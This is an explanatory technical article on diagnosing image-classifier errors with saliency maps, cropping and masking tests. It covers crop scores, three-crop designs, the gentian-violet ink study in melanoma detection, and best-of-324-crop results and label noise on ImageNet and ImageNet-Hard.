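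AttCrop always produces one box. If a map has two equally strong regions on opposite sides of a picture, the rule trims the outer edge of each and keeps everything between them. With the threshold procedure, an engineer can test the two regions separately, so it is more useful when they suspect that one object is interfering with another.

Both rules discard everything outside the box. Zou and colleagues compared AttCrop with AttWarp, which enlarges the same areas but squeezes the rest of the picture instead of removing it. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, the model Qwen-VL scored 62.4 with the ordinary image, 60.6 with AttCrop and 64.0 with AttWarp. They attribute cropping's weaker results to lost context.

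A third approach fixes the box size in advance. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) cuts a 150×150-pixel window around the map's peak. A window of that size may cut off part of a large object or include background around a small one. But every crop has the same magnification, so when an engineer compares the crop for "dog" with the crop for "bicycle", a difference in magnification cannot explain the result. Boxes drawn from a threshold usually differ in size and therefore in magnification.

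### A score for the crop

Dabkowski and Gal combine the size of a crop and the classifier's response to it in one number:

s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log p

Here a is the crop's share of the image area, p is the probability of the target class on the crop, and log is the natural logarithm. Lower values of s are better. A crop scores well if it is small and the classifier still gives the target class a high probability, which is close to the definition of a smallest sufficient region. Above the 5% floor, halving the area improves s by as much as doubling the probability, and s is negative whenever p is greater than a. The floor keeps tiny crops from producing extreme scores, and the minimum is log 0.05, about −3.0.

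Dabkowski and Gal calculated s for the true class on ImageNet, using the convolutional network GoogLeNet. They compared boxes drawn by people with boxes from several saliency methods. One was a masking model, a second network that they had trained to produce saliency maps in a single pass. Another was excitation backpropagation, which passes a signal for the class backwards through the network's positive connections. The localization error is the share of pictures in which the box did not overlap enough with a hand-drawn one.

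| Source of the box | Localization error | Average s |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth boxes | 0% | 0.284 |
| Masking model | 36.9% | 0.318 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 39.0% | 0.415 |
| Input gradient | 41.7% | 0.451 |
| Central box, half the image area | 46.3% | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.366 |

The masking model scored close to the ground-truth boxes, and all three saliency methods beat the central box. Area strongly affects the score. The central box's s is 0.721 lower than the whole image's, and 0.693 of that difference comes from halving the area. The remaining 0.028 comes from a higher probability for the true class, so GoogLeNet recognised the central crops barely better than the full images.

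Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a more awkward case with ResNet-50 on pictures held out from ImageNet's training set. The whole image scored 0.44 and the central half scored −0.09, a clear improvement in s. But halving the area should have lowered s by 0.693, and it fell by only 0.53. The typical probability of the true class, measured as a geometric mean, must therefore have dropped from about 0.64 to about 0.55. The score improved although the classifier had become worse at recognising the object. The central box even beat some of the masking models they had trained, including one that scored −0.03. (They drew boxes around only the largest region above the map's average, so their figures are not directly comparable with Dabkowski and Gal's.)

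A masking model can locate objects more accurately than another and still have a worse s. Phang and colleagues trained one masking model against a single fixed classifier and another against a changing pool of classifiers. The pool-trained model had the lower localization error, 33.4% compared with 35.7%, but the worse s, 0.13 compared with 0.07. They note that training against a pool finds regions that any classifier might use and may be inadequate for explaining a particular one.

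Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020), in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*, object that s penalises a map of a whole dog compared with a map of only its face, because the face is enough for the label. They propose measuring the share of the map's total saliency that falls inside the object's hand-drawn box. This measure suits localization, but a map that correctly shows a model relying on the background would score low. It also doesn't involve running the classifier on the crop.

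For a crop test, s is most useful when reported with a and p. An engineer can also compute s for the wrong class, where a low value means that a small part of the picture strongly supports the wrong label.

### Three crops and what their labels can mean

A thorough test of one error uses at least three crops. The first surrounds the region the map marks for the wrong class, and the second surrounds the region it marks for the true class. The third, called the exclusion crop, leaves out the wrong-class region and keeps as much of the rest of the image as possible, including the true object.

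The exclusion crop is the hardest to make. If the wrong-class box spans the middle half of the picture in both directions, the largest rectangle that avoids it is a strip along one edge, which has only a quarter of the picture's area and may not contain the true object. Covering the wrong-class region instead keeps more of the picture, but the cover itself can affect the prediction.

| Crop | New label | Hypothesis it supports | Explanations that remain possible |
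|---|---|---|---|
| Around the wrong-class region | Wrong class | This region is sufficient for the wrong label | It may show a real object of that class, a look-alike or a spurious cue |
| Around the wrong-class region | True class | The error depended on something outside the box or on the original framing | Enlargement may have made the true object easier to recognise |
| Around the wrong-class region | A third class | The wrong label needed the surroundings as well | The box may be too tight, or resizing may have distorted it |
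| Around the true-class region | True class | The model can recognise the object | Another object, the background, the object's small size or missing detail may have caused the error |
| Around the true-class region | Wrong class | Evidence for the wrong label lies on the object or close to it | The object may resemble the wrong class, or the box may include a misleading cue |
| Around the true-class region | A third class | The model does not recognise the object in this crop | It may need context or a wider margin, or may never have learned this view |
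| Excluding the wrong-class region | True class | The error needed the excluded region | The crop also removed other content and enlarged what was left |
| Excluding the wrong-class region | Wrong class | Something else in the picture also supports the wrong label | The box may have missed part of the original cue |
| Excluding the wrong-class region | A third class | The remainder has too little evidence for either class | The crop may have cut off part of the true object |

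The results are more informative together than any single row is alone. If the classifier predicts the wrong label on both the wrong-class crop and the exclusion crop, the picture probably contains at least two separate sources of support for that label. If it predicts the wrong label on the wrong-class crop but not on the exclusion crop, a single source is more likely.

The maps for a wrong class and the true class often overlap heavily, so the crops around the two regions may be almost identical. Getting the same label for both crops is then not very informative. The exclusion crop doesn't help either, because it would remove the object along with the misleading evidence. A map of the difference between the two class scores is a better starting point in this case.

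An engineer should compare the raw scores as well, since a softmax probability can rise just because rival scores fell. The engineer should also note any crop that nearly closes the gap between the correct and predicted classes' scores, even if the label stays wrong.

For a picture without a known true label, an engineer can make a crop for each of the classifier's top classes. Bargal and colleagues do this in *Guided Zoom* for the top three or five. After reading the first window for a class, they cover its centre with an 85×85-pixel black square, recompute the map and cut out the next most salient window. They repeat this once more, then add the results with weights of 0.4 for the original prediction and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the successive windows.

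On a collection of 200 bird species, this raised the accuracy of ResNet-101 from 82.3% to 85.4% with five candidates. A separate network, trained on such windows, labelled them, so the gain doesn't show that ResNet-101 could label them correctly. Each window also adds only the probability of the class it was chosen for, but in debugging the probabilities of the other classes matter too. If the window chosen for one species gets a higher probability for another, that suggests which features the model confuses.

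### An invented example: a dog beside a bicycle

Suppose a photograph shows a dog standing next to a bicycle. The dataset labels it "dog", but the classifier predicts "bicycle". An engineer computes a saliency map for each class and crops the photograph around each highlighted region. The two crops don't overlap.

| Input | Probability of "bicycle" | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.70 | 0.10 |
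| Bicycle crop | 0.90 | not needed here |
| Dog crop, 20% of the image area | at most 0.20 | 0.80 |

The bicycle crop shows that the bicycle region is sufficient for the wrong label. The classifier correctly identified a real bicycle, but the dataset label names the dog. The dog crop shows that the classifier can recognise this dog, and because the crop contains no bicycle, it also serves as an exclusion crop.

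For the target class "dog", the full image has a = 1 and p = 0.10, so

s = log 1 − log 0.10 = 2.30

The dog crop has a = 0.20 and p = 0.80, so

s = log 0.20 − log 0.80 = −1.39

The score falls by 3.69. The smaller area accounts for 1.61 of this and the higher probability for 2.08. The crop is excellent by this measure, but s does not show why the probability rose.

One explanation is competition, meaning that the classifier recognised both objects but gave the bicycle a higher score. If removing the bicycle eliminated its probability and left every other score unchanged, the dog's probability would rise to 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33. That would make "dog" the label if the remaining 0.20 in the full image is spread thinly over the other classes, but it is well short of 0.80. The bicycle may also have lowered the dog's own score, because a feature that supports one class can count against another.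 Competition could then account for the rest of the rise.

The other explanation is scale. The crop covers a fifth of the image, so resizing it to the full input makes the dog about 2.2 times as large in each direction. In the full image, the bicycle's score exceeds the dog's by log 7, or 1.95. If enlarging the dog raised its score by more than 1.95, the classifier would predict "dog" even if the bicycle were still in view and kept the same score.

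The crop removed the bicycle and enlarged the dog at the same time, so these results cannot show whether competition or scale explains the new prediction. Covering the bicycle without enlarging the dog would test competition, and a control crop that enlarges the dog but keeps the bicycle would test scale.

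## Which faults has the method found, and how were they confirmed?

### Another object in the scene

*CNN Fixations* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) includes real counterparts to the invented dog and bicycle example. It shows ImageNet photographs, each containing several objects, for which the convolutional network VGG predicted an object that was in the picture but not in the dataset's label, such as a loafer or a macaque.

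The saliency method traces the predicted label back through the network, one layer at a time. It starts at the output unit for that label and finds the units in the layer below that raised its value, meaning those whose activation times the connecting weight is positive. In a convolutional layer, it follows only the channel that contributed most. When the trace reaches the image's pixels, the method discards isolated ones and blurs the rest into a map.

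In these photographs the maps highlighted the loafer and the macaque. Mopuri and colleagues didn't cover or crop anything, but the maps are fairly convincing here. A person can see the object, and VGG has 1,000 possible labels, so it would be an odd coincidence if it predicted "loafer" without using the loafer. The maps don't show whether VGG could also have recognised the labelled object. Cropping out the loafer would help to test that.

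Levin and colleagues did alter their images. Their method, parameter-space saliency, looks first for the filters at fault and only then for the pixels. It uses the loss L, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, which is high when the true class has a low probability. For every weight θ_i in the network they compute

s_i = |∂L / ∂θ_i|

and average the results over the weights of each filter k to get s̄_k. Early filters have high values for almost any image. To find the filters that are unusual for this one, they subtract the filter's mean μ_k over a set of images held out from training and divide by its standard deviation σ_k:

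ŝ_k = (s̄_k − μ_k) / σ_k

Another gradient is then used to find the pixels that most affect the ten filters with the highest ŝ_k. The loss depends on the true label, so an engineer needs that label to make the map.

To check that these filters contribute to errors, Levin and colleagues switched them off in ResNet-50 for every photograph it had misclassified in ImageNet's validation set. Switching off the 100 highest-ranked filters lowered the confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. Switching off about 30 filters corrected the most errors, 12%.

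Levin and colleagues masked the most salient 5% of pixels in misclassified photographs, about 2,500 pixels of a 224×224 image, and kept the photographs in which confidence in the true class rose by at least 25%. From these they picked representative cases. In the five that they display together, the mask changed ResNet-50's prediction to the dataset's label. In two of the five, the network had named another object before masking. They write that many errors have this cause, but the examples show only that a fault occurs, not how often, because they give no count and their selection rule excludes errors that a small mask cannot improve.

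An object that merely looks like something else can cause the same trouble. VGG labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart", and Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, traced the label to a fence on the coast and the fence's reflection. They used a structured attention graph, a diagram that shows how a classifier's confidence changes as regions disappear. They build one as follows:

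1. Divide the image into a 7×7 grid of patches.
2. Search for small sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the full image's confidence when the rest of the image is black.
3. Pick three of these sets that overlap as little as possible, and put them at the top of the graph.
4. Remove one patch at a time from each set and record the new confidence in a node below it. Stop following a branch when its confidence falls below 40%.

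VGG's confidence in "shopping cart" was over 83% when both the fence and its reflection were visible. With only the fence visible, it was 52%, which still made "shopping cart" the top class. The reflection alone was not enough to produce the label. The fence is therefore a sufficient region, and adding the reflection increases the model's confidence. An ordinary saliency map could mark both areas but would not show how they combine.

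Each node in the graph records a real run of the classifier, so the graph is stronger evidence than a saliency map, but it shows only which regions are sufficient for the prediction. To find out whether the fence and reflection are also a destroying region, an engineer would have to cover them and leave the rest of the shore visible. Shitole and colleagues give the same kind of graph for three more VGG errors: a recreational vehicle labelled "golf cart", a library labelled "prison" and a racing car labelled "space shuttle".

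The reported figures leave it unclear how often an image has several separate sufficient regions. For VGG on ImageNet's validation set, one table gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per image, with two as the most common number. Another table, for the same search, gives 79% of images exactly one, so the tables are probably not both right.

Shitole and colleagues tested whether people can predict how covering part of an image changes a classifier's confidence. They divided 60 students into three groups and showed each student ten pictures. For each picture, the student guessed which of two partly covered versions would get the higher confidence for the original label. Students averaged 8.6 correct answers with structured attention graphs, 5.3 with Grad-CAM maps and 5.4 with maps from another method, I-GOS. Random guessing would average 5. The near-chance scores with maps are a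 good reason to run the altered image through the classifier instead of inferring the result from a map.

### Misleading features of the right object

Sometimes the salient pixels lie on the labelled object itself, and masking them still corrects the prediction. Levin and colleagues found this especially with animals. With a dog's ears masked, ResNet-50 predicted the correct breed, and with the spots on a ray masked, it predicted the correct kind of ray.

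A map that marks the whole animal would be little use for finding such a fault. When Levin and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for the wrong label on pictures containing only the target object, the maps covered the entire object, whereas maps from their own method picked out particular features. Masking suits this fault better than cropping, because a rectangle that leaves out the ears usually loses part of the head as well.

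The evidence is weaker for errors caused by part of the object itself than for errors caused by something outside it. Levin and colleagues compared masking salient pixels with masking random ones over a large set of errors, but they masked only pixels outside the target object. The ear and spot examples have no such comparison, and the researchers chose them because the mask helped. A fair control would mask the same number of pixels elsewhere on the same dog. If that also corrected the breed, the original correction would not show that the ears in particular caused the error.

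In other pictures, the salient pixels densely covered the target, and masking them lowered the confidence in the true class. Levin and colleagues suggest using such cases to find pictures where the object itself confuses the network. Masking or cropping helps little with these pictures because the evidence for both labels is in the same place. No crop in a large fixed set corrects the images in ImageNet-Hard, and some of them may have this problem.

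*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) presents a method for this sort of error. It produces counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to differ for the model to give another label. The method compares regions of a misclassified picture with regions of correctly classified ones rather than generating new images. It measures the regions' similarity and weights the contribution of each component. It isolates the features that matter in a region with Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every possible order of adding the features. Zhang and colleagues report that the method captures finer and more intuitively meaningful regions than earlier methods. This would help an engineer decide which part of a bird or dog to cover. But a region can make sense to a person without having caused the error, so the engineer would still have to cover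 it and run the classifier again.

### Background

One of the five errors that Levin and colleagues show together comes from the background, and masking the most salient 5% of pixels corrected it. The shark labelled "killer whale" is more complicated because its saliency map highlights the seal, the boat and parts of the sky. The Grad-CAM map for "killer whale" puts much less weight on the boat and the sky.

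Levin and colleagues also recomputed their map after adding random noise to the shark photograph. As the noise increased, the marks on the sky faded and the map concentrated on the seal. The network still classified the photograph as "killer whale" at noise levels up to 10%. Levin and colleagues interpret this to mean that the error had two separate causes: the network's dependence on background details, which noise destroys, and the seal, which remains visible. The maps are the only evidence for this interpretation, and covering only the sky would test it.

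Their comparison of salient and random masks over many errors is better evidence that surroundings matter. They trained a ResNet-50 on half of ImageNet's training pictures and took its errors from the other half. But they counted everything outside the target object's box as surroundings, including other objects, so the result doesn't show whether the network was confused by the background or responding to a second object. The label may need to change if the network correctly identified a second object, while the training data may need more variety if it relied on grass or water.

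For some classes, the target can't be clearly separated from the background. "Seashore" and "library" name a whole scene, so the fence in the seashore picture is arguably part of the target. An engineer debugging such a class has no object to crop to and can only ask which parts of the scene support which label.

### A marking or artefact

The best-confirmed fault comes from dermatology. Surgeons mark skin with gentian violet ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affects a network that recognises melanoma. The network was approved in Europe as a medical device, and its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 magnified skin images.

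Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas), first without ink and then with ink. They made a third set by hand-cropping the inked images to the lesion, which removed the ink. The network gave every version a probability of melanoma.

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas the network flagged, and specificity is the share of benign moles it cleared. The false alarm counts in the table are calculated from the specificity and the number of moles, 107. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen mole.

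| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. The 95% confidence intervals for specificity, 76.0% to 89.8% without ink and 36.7% to 55.2% with it, do not overlap. Sensitivity hardly changed; the difference was one lesion among only 23 melanomas.

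The study's strength is that every lesion appears in all three versions, so no difference between patients, lesions or diagnoses can explain the extra false alarms. Comparing inked and clean photographs from a hospital's archive would have been weaker evidence, because doctors probably mark suspicious lesions more often, and the inked moles might have looked more like melanomas to begin with. The network also cleared 90 of the moles without ink, so a general inability to recognise them can't explain the result either. The two photographs of each mole may differ slightly in framing or lighting, but this is unlikely to account for 41 more false alarms.

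Winkler and colleagues also computed heat maps with the input gradient, and these linked the markings to the false alarms. The researchers drew the crops around the lesion by hand rather than deriving them from the maps. The maps supported the explanation, but on their own they would have shown only that the network's output was sensitive to the inked pixels. The paired photographs were needed to show that ink raised the melanoma score, and by enough to change the diagnosis of dozens of moles.

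Cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. The clean photographs gave 17 false alarms and the cropped images gave 3, so something else about the crop must have helped eliminate the other 14, perhaps the loss of surrounding skin or a larger view of the lesion. Without the clean photographs, an engineer would have credited the removal of the ink with the whole drop from 58 false alarms to 3.

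The AUC also fell, which suggests that ink affected some lesions' scores more than others and that a higher threshold for diagnosing melanoma could recover only part of the lost specificity. If ink had raised every score by the same amount, each melanoma would have kept its rank relative to each mole, the AUC would have stayed the same, and a higher threshold would have recovered all the lost specificity.

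Winkler and colleagues suspect that markings were common in the melanoma images used for training, and that the network came to associate ink with melanoma. Confirming this would require counting the markings in the training data or retraining the network without them. They advise keeping ink out of images meant for such a network.

Later, Winkler, Sies, Fink and colleagues tested another artefact, the scale bar that some systems superimpose on skin images. No bar changed sensitivity significantly. Four bars lowered specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, where 0% means that the network flagged every benign lesion as melanoma. Only two bars reduced the AUC significantly, to as little as 0.520, which is close to guessing. The results for the other two of the four are consistent with the bars raising all the scores by similar amounts. A scale bar contains no information about the lesion, so these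 results are hard to explain except as an effect of the overlay.

Whether a marking does harm depends on the classes. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* trained a network to distinguish two stages of melanoma and kept the photographs that had surgical markings. The paper explains that ink was probably less of a problem because every lesion in the dataset needed surgery and none was benign. It does mention a theoretical risk that doctors outline the more suspicious lesions, such as thick melanomas, in which case ink would again be associated with one of the classes. The paper raises this risk in its discussion of the results and did not test it with paired images.

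### A wrong or incomplete dataset label

VGG labelled a picture "loafer", and the picture did contain a loafer, so the network's answer was defensible and the dataset's label was incomplete. Mopuri and colleagues call such images ambiguously labelled and propose using their maps to improve the annotations. The map helps a reviewer find a small or off-centre object, but the reviewer has to decide whether the label fits.

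A crop test cannot establish whether the network's original prediction was wrong. Levin and colleagues display five errors together, and in one of them they judge the network's label better than the dataset's. Masking 5% of the pixels changed the network's answer to the dataset's label in this case too, replacing a better answer with a worse one. Any count of corrected errors based only on label changes can therefore include pictures where the original prediction needed no correction.

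### From one error to a claim about the model

Winkler and colleagues started with a suspected cue and built photographs to test it, but an engineer more often starts with a set of errors and has to work out what they have in common. One way is to group the errors by the parts of the network involved. Levin and colleagues compared images by their lists of filter values ŝ_k and found that the nearest neighbours of a misclassified picture were mostly errors between the same two classes, in either direction. One group contained beagles labelled "basset hound" and basset hounds labelled "beagle". These pictures were taken from above or did not show the legs, and leg length is a major difference between the breeds.

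Some of this agreement follows from the method itself, because the calculation uses the true label and the derivative of the loss depends on which classes the network confused. The hidden legs are more informative because nothing in the calculation refers to them. When Levin and colleagues searched for neighbours using the network's ordinary image features instead, the pictures looked more alike. But the network had classified most of them correctly, so a picture can resemble a misclassified one without sharing the cause of the error.

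Another way is to group the salient crops. Tersol Montserrat, Loftus and Daihes did this at SignalPET, a veterinary radiology company, with a classifier that detects broken limbs in animal X-rays. In *A Saliency-based Clustering Framework for Identifying Aberrant Predictions* (2023), they call a prediction aberrant if it rests on features very different from those that define the class, even if the label is right. For example, a network might predict a fracture because of the letter "R" that marks the right side of an X-ray.

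They computed a Grad-CAM map for each of 3,970 X-rays and cropped the image to the salient region. A second network turned each crop and its map into a short list of numbers, and a nearest-neighbour method sorted these lists into six groups. They chose six partly from statistical scores and partly by looking for visual features such as vertical lines, medical devices or crops that showed too much of the animal.

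Radiologists then reviewed crops that matched the true fracture location poorly and judged whether each was at least a reasonable place to look for a fracture. Of the predictions, 81% were aberrant in one group, mostly zoomed-out crops, and 25% in another, mostly crops without lines. The rates in the remaining four groups were below 5%.

To fix this, the company excluded the two worst groups from its product. The original classifier had a precision of 76.8%, the share of its reported fractures that were real. In the four remaining groups, precision was between 91.8% and 100%. Recall, the share of real fractures found, fell by 7.2% when Tersol Montserrat and colleagues left aberrant predictions out of the calculation. For the group with 25% aberrant predictions, the paper gives a precision of 91.5% in the text but 0% in a caption. If the caption is correct, the filter discards only false alarms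 from that group, but if the text is correct, it discards mostly real fractures.

This filter can improve a product, but it does not change the classifier. The groups contain both correct predictions and errors, and a description such as "crops without lines" does not yet identify a cause. To turn a group into a claim about the model, the engineer has to name a cue that someone can add or remove, for example, "The letter R raises the predicted probability of a fracture."

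The next step is to test the cue on images that played no part in suggesting it. With n new images and f for the model's probability of the wrong class, the average effect of the cue is

E = (1/n) Σ_i [ f(x_i with the cue) − f(x_i without it) ]

Winkler and colleagues had the right kind of pairs for this calculation. Levin and colleagues measured E directly when they pasted the seal and boat onto other shark photographs. But they did not report pasting an unrelated object of the same size, so some of the rise in "killer whale" could come from pasting any object. For the beagles, the equivalent test would be to crop the legs out of correctly labelled photographs and count how many the classifier then labels as basset hounds.

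If E is large, the engineer can change the training data so that the cue no longer goes with the class, retrain the model and measure E again. Selvaraju and colleagues came close to this when they rebalanced the doctors and nurses in their training pictures. The retrained model was more accurate on a balanced test set, which is encouraging but indirect evidence. Covering the hair again would be a more specific test, because if the model has stopped using hairstyles, its answer should change less than before. Experiments with planted spurious cues make this easier to check because the researchers know the fault in advance.

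Levin and colleagues tried to repair ResNet-50 by adjusting about 150 of its filters, 0.6% of the total, with one training step on a single misclassified image. They then looked at that image's ten nearest neighbours among the errors in ImageNet-v2, a separately collected test set. Adjusting the most salient filters corrected more of these neighbours than adjusting random ones, so the errors seem to come from the same fault. But the adjustments also introduced new errors, so the second round of tests should also include images without the cue.

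## How often does a better crop correct the label?

Researchers chose most of the corrected errors described so far because a mask or a new framing had corrected them, so they are a poor guide to how often this works. To measure a rate, Taesiri and colleagues cut the same 324 crops from every photograph in ImageNet's validation set, ran six classifiers on the crops, and counted a photograph as a success if at least one crop got the true label. They used no saliency map, so the result is an upper limit on how much these crops could help, not a measure of how well a map finds the right crop.

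### The best of 324 crops

Taesiri and colleagues resized each photograph until its shorter side had one of 36 lengths, from 10 to 1,024 pixels. They then divided each resized photograph into a 3×3 grid and cut a 224×224 crop centred on each cell. A crop covers just under 5% of a square photograph at the largest scale, while at the smallest the whole photograph takes up a tiny part of the crop and the rest is black.

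They also searched for the 36 most useful crops for each classifier. The search first picked the crop that led the classifier to the true label on the most photographs, then the crop that did so on the most remaining photographs, and so on.

| Classifier | Standard crop | Best of 36 | Best of 324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16% | 85.19% | 90.03% |
| VGG-16 | 71.37% | 92.30% | 95.30% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 94.46% | 96.78% |
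| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 95.05% | 97.19% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 94.19% | 96.78% |

For ResNet-50, some crop gave the true label for about 87% of the photographs that the standard crop got wrong.

Larger scales helped more than smaller ones. For 7.59% of the photographs, ResNet-50 gave the true label only at scales above 224 pixels, and for 0.40% only at scales below 224. The comparison favours the larger scales, though, because they supply 234 of the 324 crops and include the standard scale of 256. Shrinking the picture mattered more for ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white drawings, where 2.23% of the images were labelled correctly only at the smaller scales. In one of these drawings, the standard crop cut off part of an animal's body.

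Taesiri and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may have improved since 2012 largely by getting better at finding the relevant part of an image, and less by getting better at classifying it. They note that AlexNet with its best crop beats the 87.8% that ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, reached with one crop. The comparison favors AlexNet, because it had 324 attempts and the best was chosen using the correct label, while ConvNeXt had one attempt.

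### How much of this is chance?

Best-of-N accuracy is unattainable in practice, because choosing the right crop from the N requires knowing the true label. A photograph counts as a success even if the classifier mislabels 323 of its 324 crops. One of the 324 is also nearly identical to the standard crop, so the others can add successes but almost never remove any.

Accuracy with the best of many crops can rank classifiers differently from ordinary accuracy. In another run by Taesiri and colleagues, ConvNeXt-Base scored higher than ViT-B/32 with one crop (83.49% vs. 75.75%) but slightly lower with the best of 324 crops (97.16% vs. 97.19%).

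Taesiri and colleagues compare their results with random guessing, for which they use N/1000. This gives 3.6% for 36 crops and 32.4% for 324. The formula is exact for someone who guesses N different labels out of 1,000. If each guess is independent and labels can repeat, the chance that at least one of 324 is right is

1 − (1 − 1/1000)^324 = 1 − 0.999^324 ≈ 27.7%

The two formulas differ more when there are fewer classes. ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, has 200 classes. For this dataset, N/200 is 1.62, which can't be a probability, and Taesiri and colleagues put chance at 100%. The formula for independent guesses gives 80.3%.

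Both formulas understate the problem because they treat all 1,000 labels as equally likely, when the true class often ranks just behind the predicted one. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, Bargal and colleagues report a top-1 accuracy of 86.9% and a top-5 accuracy of 98.9%, so the true class ranked second to fifth in about 92% of the errors. A slightly different crop may reorder the top classes.

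If a classifier has probability q of labeling each of N crops of a photograph correctly, independently of the others, the probability that it labels at least one correctly is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

| q | Best of 36 | Best of 324 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (random guessing) | 3.5% | 27.7% |
| 1% | 30.4% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 84.2% | over 99.9% |

A classifier that gets the true label on one crop in a hundred would therefore appear to label nearly every photograph correctly. Real crops overlap and tend to get the same labels, which lowers these figures, but the table shows how quickly small probabilities add up.

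In a separate experiment, Taesiri and colleagues blacked out the labelled object in every photograph. ResNet-50 still gave the true label for 6.18% of the photographs with the standard crop, and for 30.30% with at least one of roughly 200 crops. They conclude that backgrounds contain useful information, and some clearly do, since ResNet-50 recognised a masked axolotl. But trying more crops raised the success rate almost fivefold even with the object hidden, and luck probably accounts for some of the increase.

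A crop can often produce the dataset label even when that label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) repeated the 324-crop experiment and checked the labels against ReImageNet, a new set of annotations for which people drew a box around every noticeable object. The results cover photographs where ResNet-50's prediction from the standard crop disagreed with the dataset label. When the label was valid, at least one crop led the model to predict it in 90.0% of cases. When the label named a class that the annotators had not found in the picture, the figure was still 78.3%.

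At least one of the 324 crops produces the "true" label almost as often when that label is wrong as when it is right. Guo suggests that some crop frames an object similar to the one the label names. About 28% of ResNet-50's errors had a wrong label, so roughly a quarter of the apparent corrections replaced the network's answer with a false one. That share is approximate, because ReImageNet and an earlier relabelling project, ReaL, disagree about whether the original label is right for 14% of the photographs.

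### Images that no crop corrects

When Taesiri and colleagues accepted either the original ImageNet label or any class from ReaL, the best classifier reached 98.91% with 324 crops. About 200 photographs, or 0.39%, defeated all five of the classifiers trained on ImageNet. They sort these into four kinds:

- **Too little information.** The picture is dark, blurred or noisy, or something hides the object.
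- **Rare cases.** The main object has an unusual form or pose, or appears in an unusual rendition.
- **Illusions.** Something in the picture is misleading, such as a shadow that looks like a staircase.
- **Many objects.** The picture contains objects of several classes, and the accepted labels don't cover all of them.

In the last kind, as with the loafer, the fault may lie with the labels.

Taesiri and colleagues then built a test set, ImageNet-Hard, from images that a model still misclassified after cropping. They ran CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and several related collections, including drawings, artistic renditions, photographs of objects in unusual poses, and versions of ImageNet with added fog, snow or noise. They kept an image only if CLIP failed on all 324 crops. The first author then flagged 3,133 images with doubtful labels, and after 41 students reviewed them, the team removed 2,280.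 They then removed images from classes that are hard to tell apart, such as "tub" and "bathtub", which left 10,980 images.

In 2023, with ordinary preprocessing and no search over crops, ResNet-50 scored 14.74% on ImageNet-Hard and ViT-B/32 scored 18.52%. EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network that takes images 800 pixels wide, had the best score at 39.00%. Its score fell to 28.42% when Taesiri and colleagues used an image generator to enlarge the images and add detail before classification.

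Guo's 2026 results suggest modest progress. The best of 103 public classifiers scored 42.2%. Many of the classifiers were older networks and none were general-purpose multimodal assistants, so the results don't show what the strongest systems of 2026 could do.

Wrong labels also limit the scores. Guo matched the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard with their new annotations and found that 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. Taesiri and colleagues had inspected images and estimated 14.7% label noise for the whole benchmark. When Guo added the corrected classes to the accepted answers, the best score rose from 42.2% to 55.5%.

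That increase overstates the effect of the wrong labels, because answers that matched them still counted as correct. On the ImageNet photographs, Guo also tried accepting only classes that annotators had found in the picture. The best model's accuracy then rose by one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained credit for some answers previously marked wrong and lost credit for some that had matched a wrong label. Many of these images are therefore hard for reasons other than their labels.

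Guo also applied the selection rule for ImageNet-Hard to the whole ImageNet validation set. CLIP failed on all 324 crops for 3.3% of the photographs, and 53.6% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the full set. If no crop produces the assigned label, it makes sense for an engineer to check the label before concluding that the model never learned the class.

### When zooming in makes things worse

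Taesiri and colleagues also varied the scale of a single central crop, from 128 to 448 pixels, on ImageNet-A and on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual poses. Zooming in raised the accuracy of every classifier trained on ImageNet. CLIP became less accurate as the scale moved above or below the standard 256. They conclude that CLIP needs some background to recognise an object and performs poorly on tight crops.

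Their masking experiments make that explanation less certain. When they blacked out everything outside the box around the labelled object in ImageNet photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell only from 75.03% to 74.46%, while ResNet-50's fell from 75.75% to 68.02%. If CLIP depended on what the background contains, its accuracy should have fallen further.

The results would be consistent if CLIP needed space around the object, or the whole object at a familiar size, and what filled the space had little effect. The two experiments used different datasets, so the background may also matter more in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Either way, testing CLIP with a tight crop may break a correct prediction for reasons unrelated to the original error, so a wider margin is safer.

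### Choosing a crop without the true label

For new photographs, a method has to choose or combine crops without knowing the correct label. Taesiri and colleagues tried two simple rules on the crops with scales above 224. One averages each class's probability across all the crops. The other takes each class's highest probability from any crop, so the prediction comes from the most confident crop.

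| Classifier | Standard crop | Average of crops | Most confident crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 77.30% | 73.24% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 79.31% | 74.35% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 74.45% | 70.01% |

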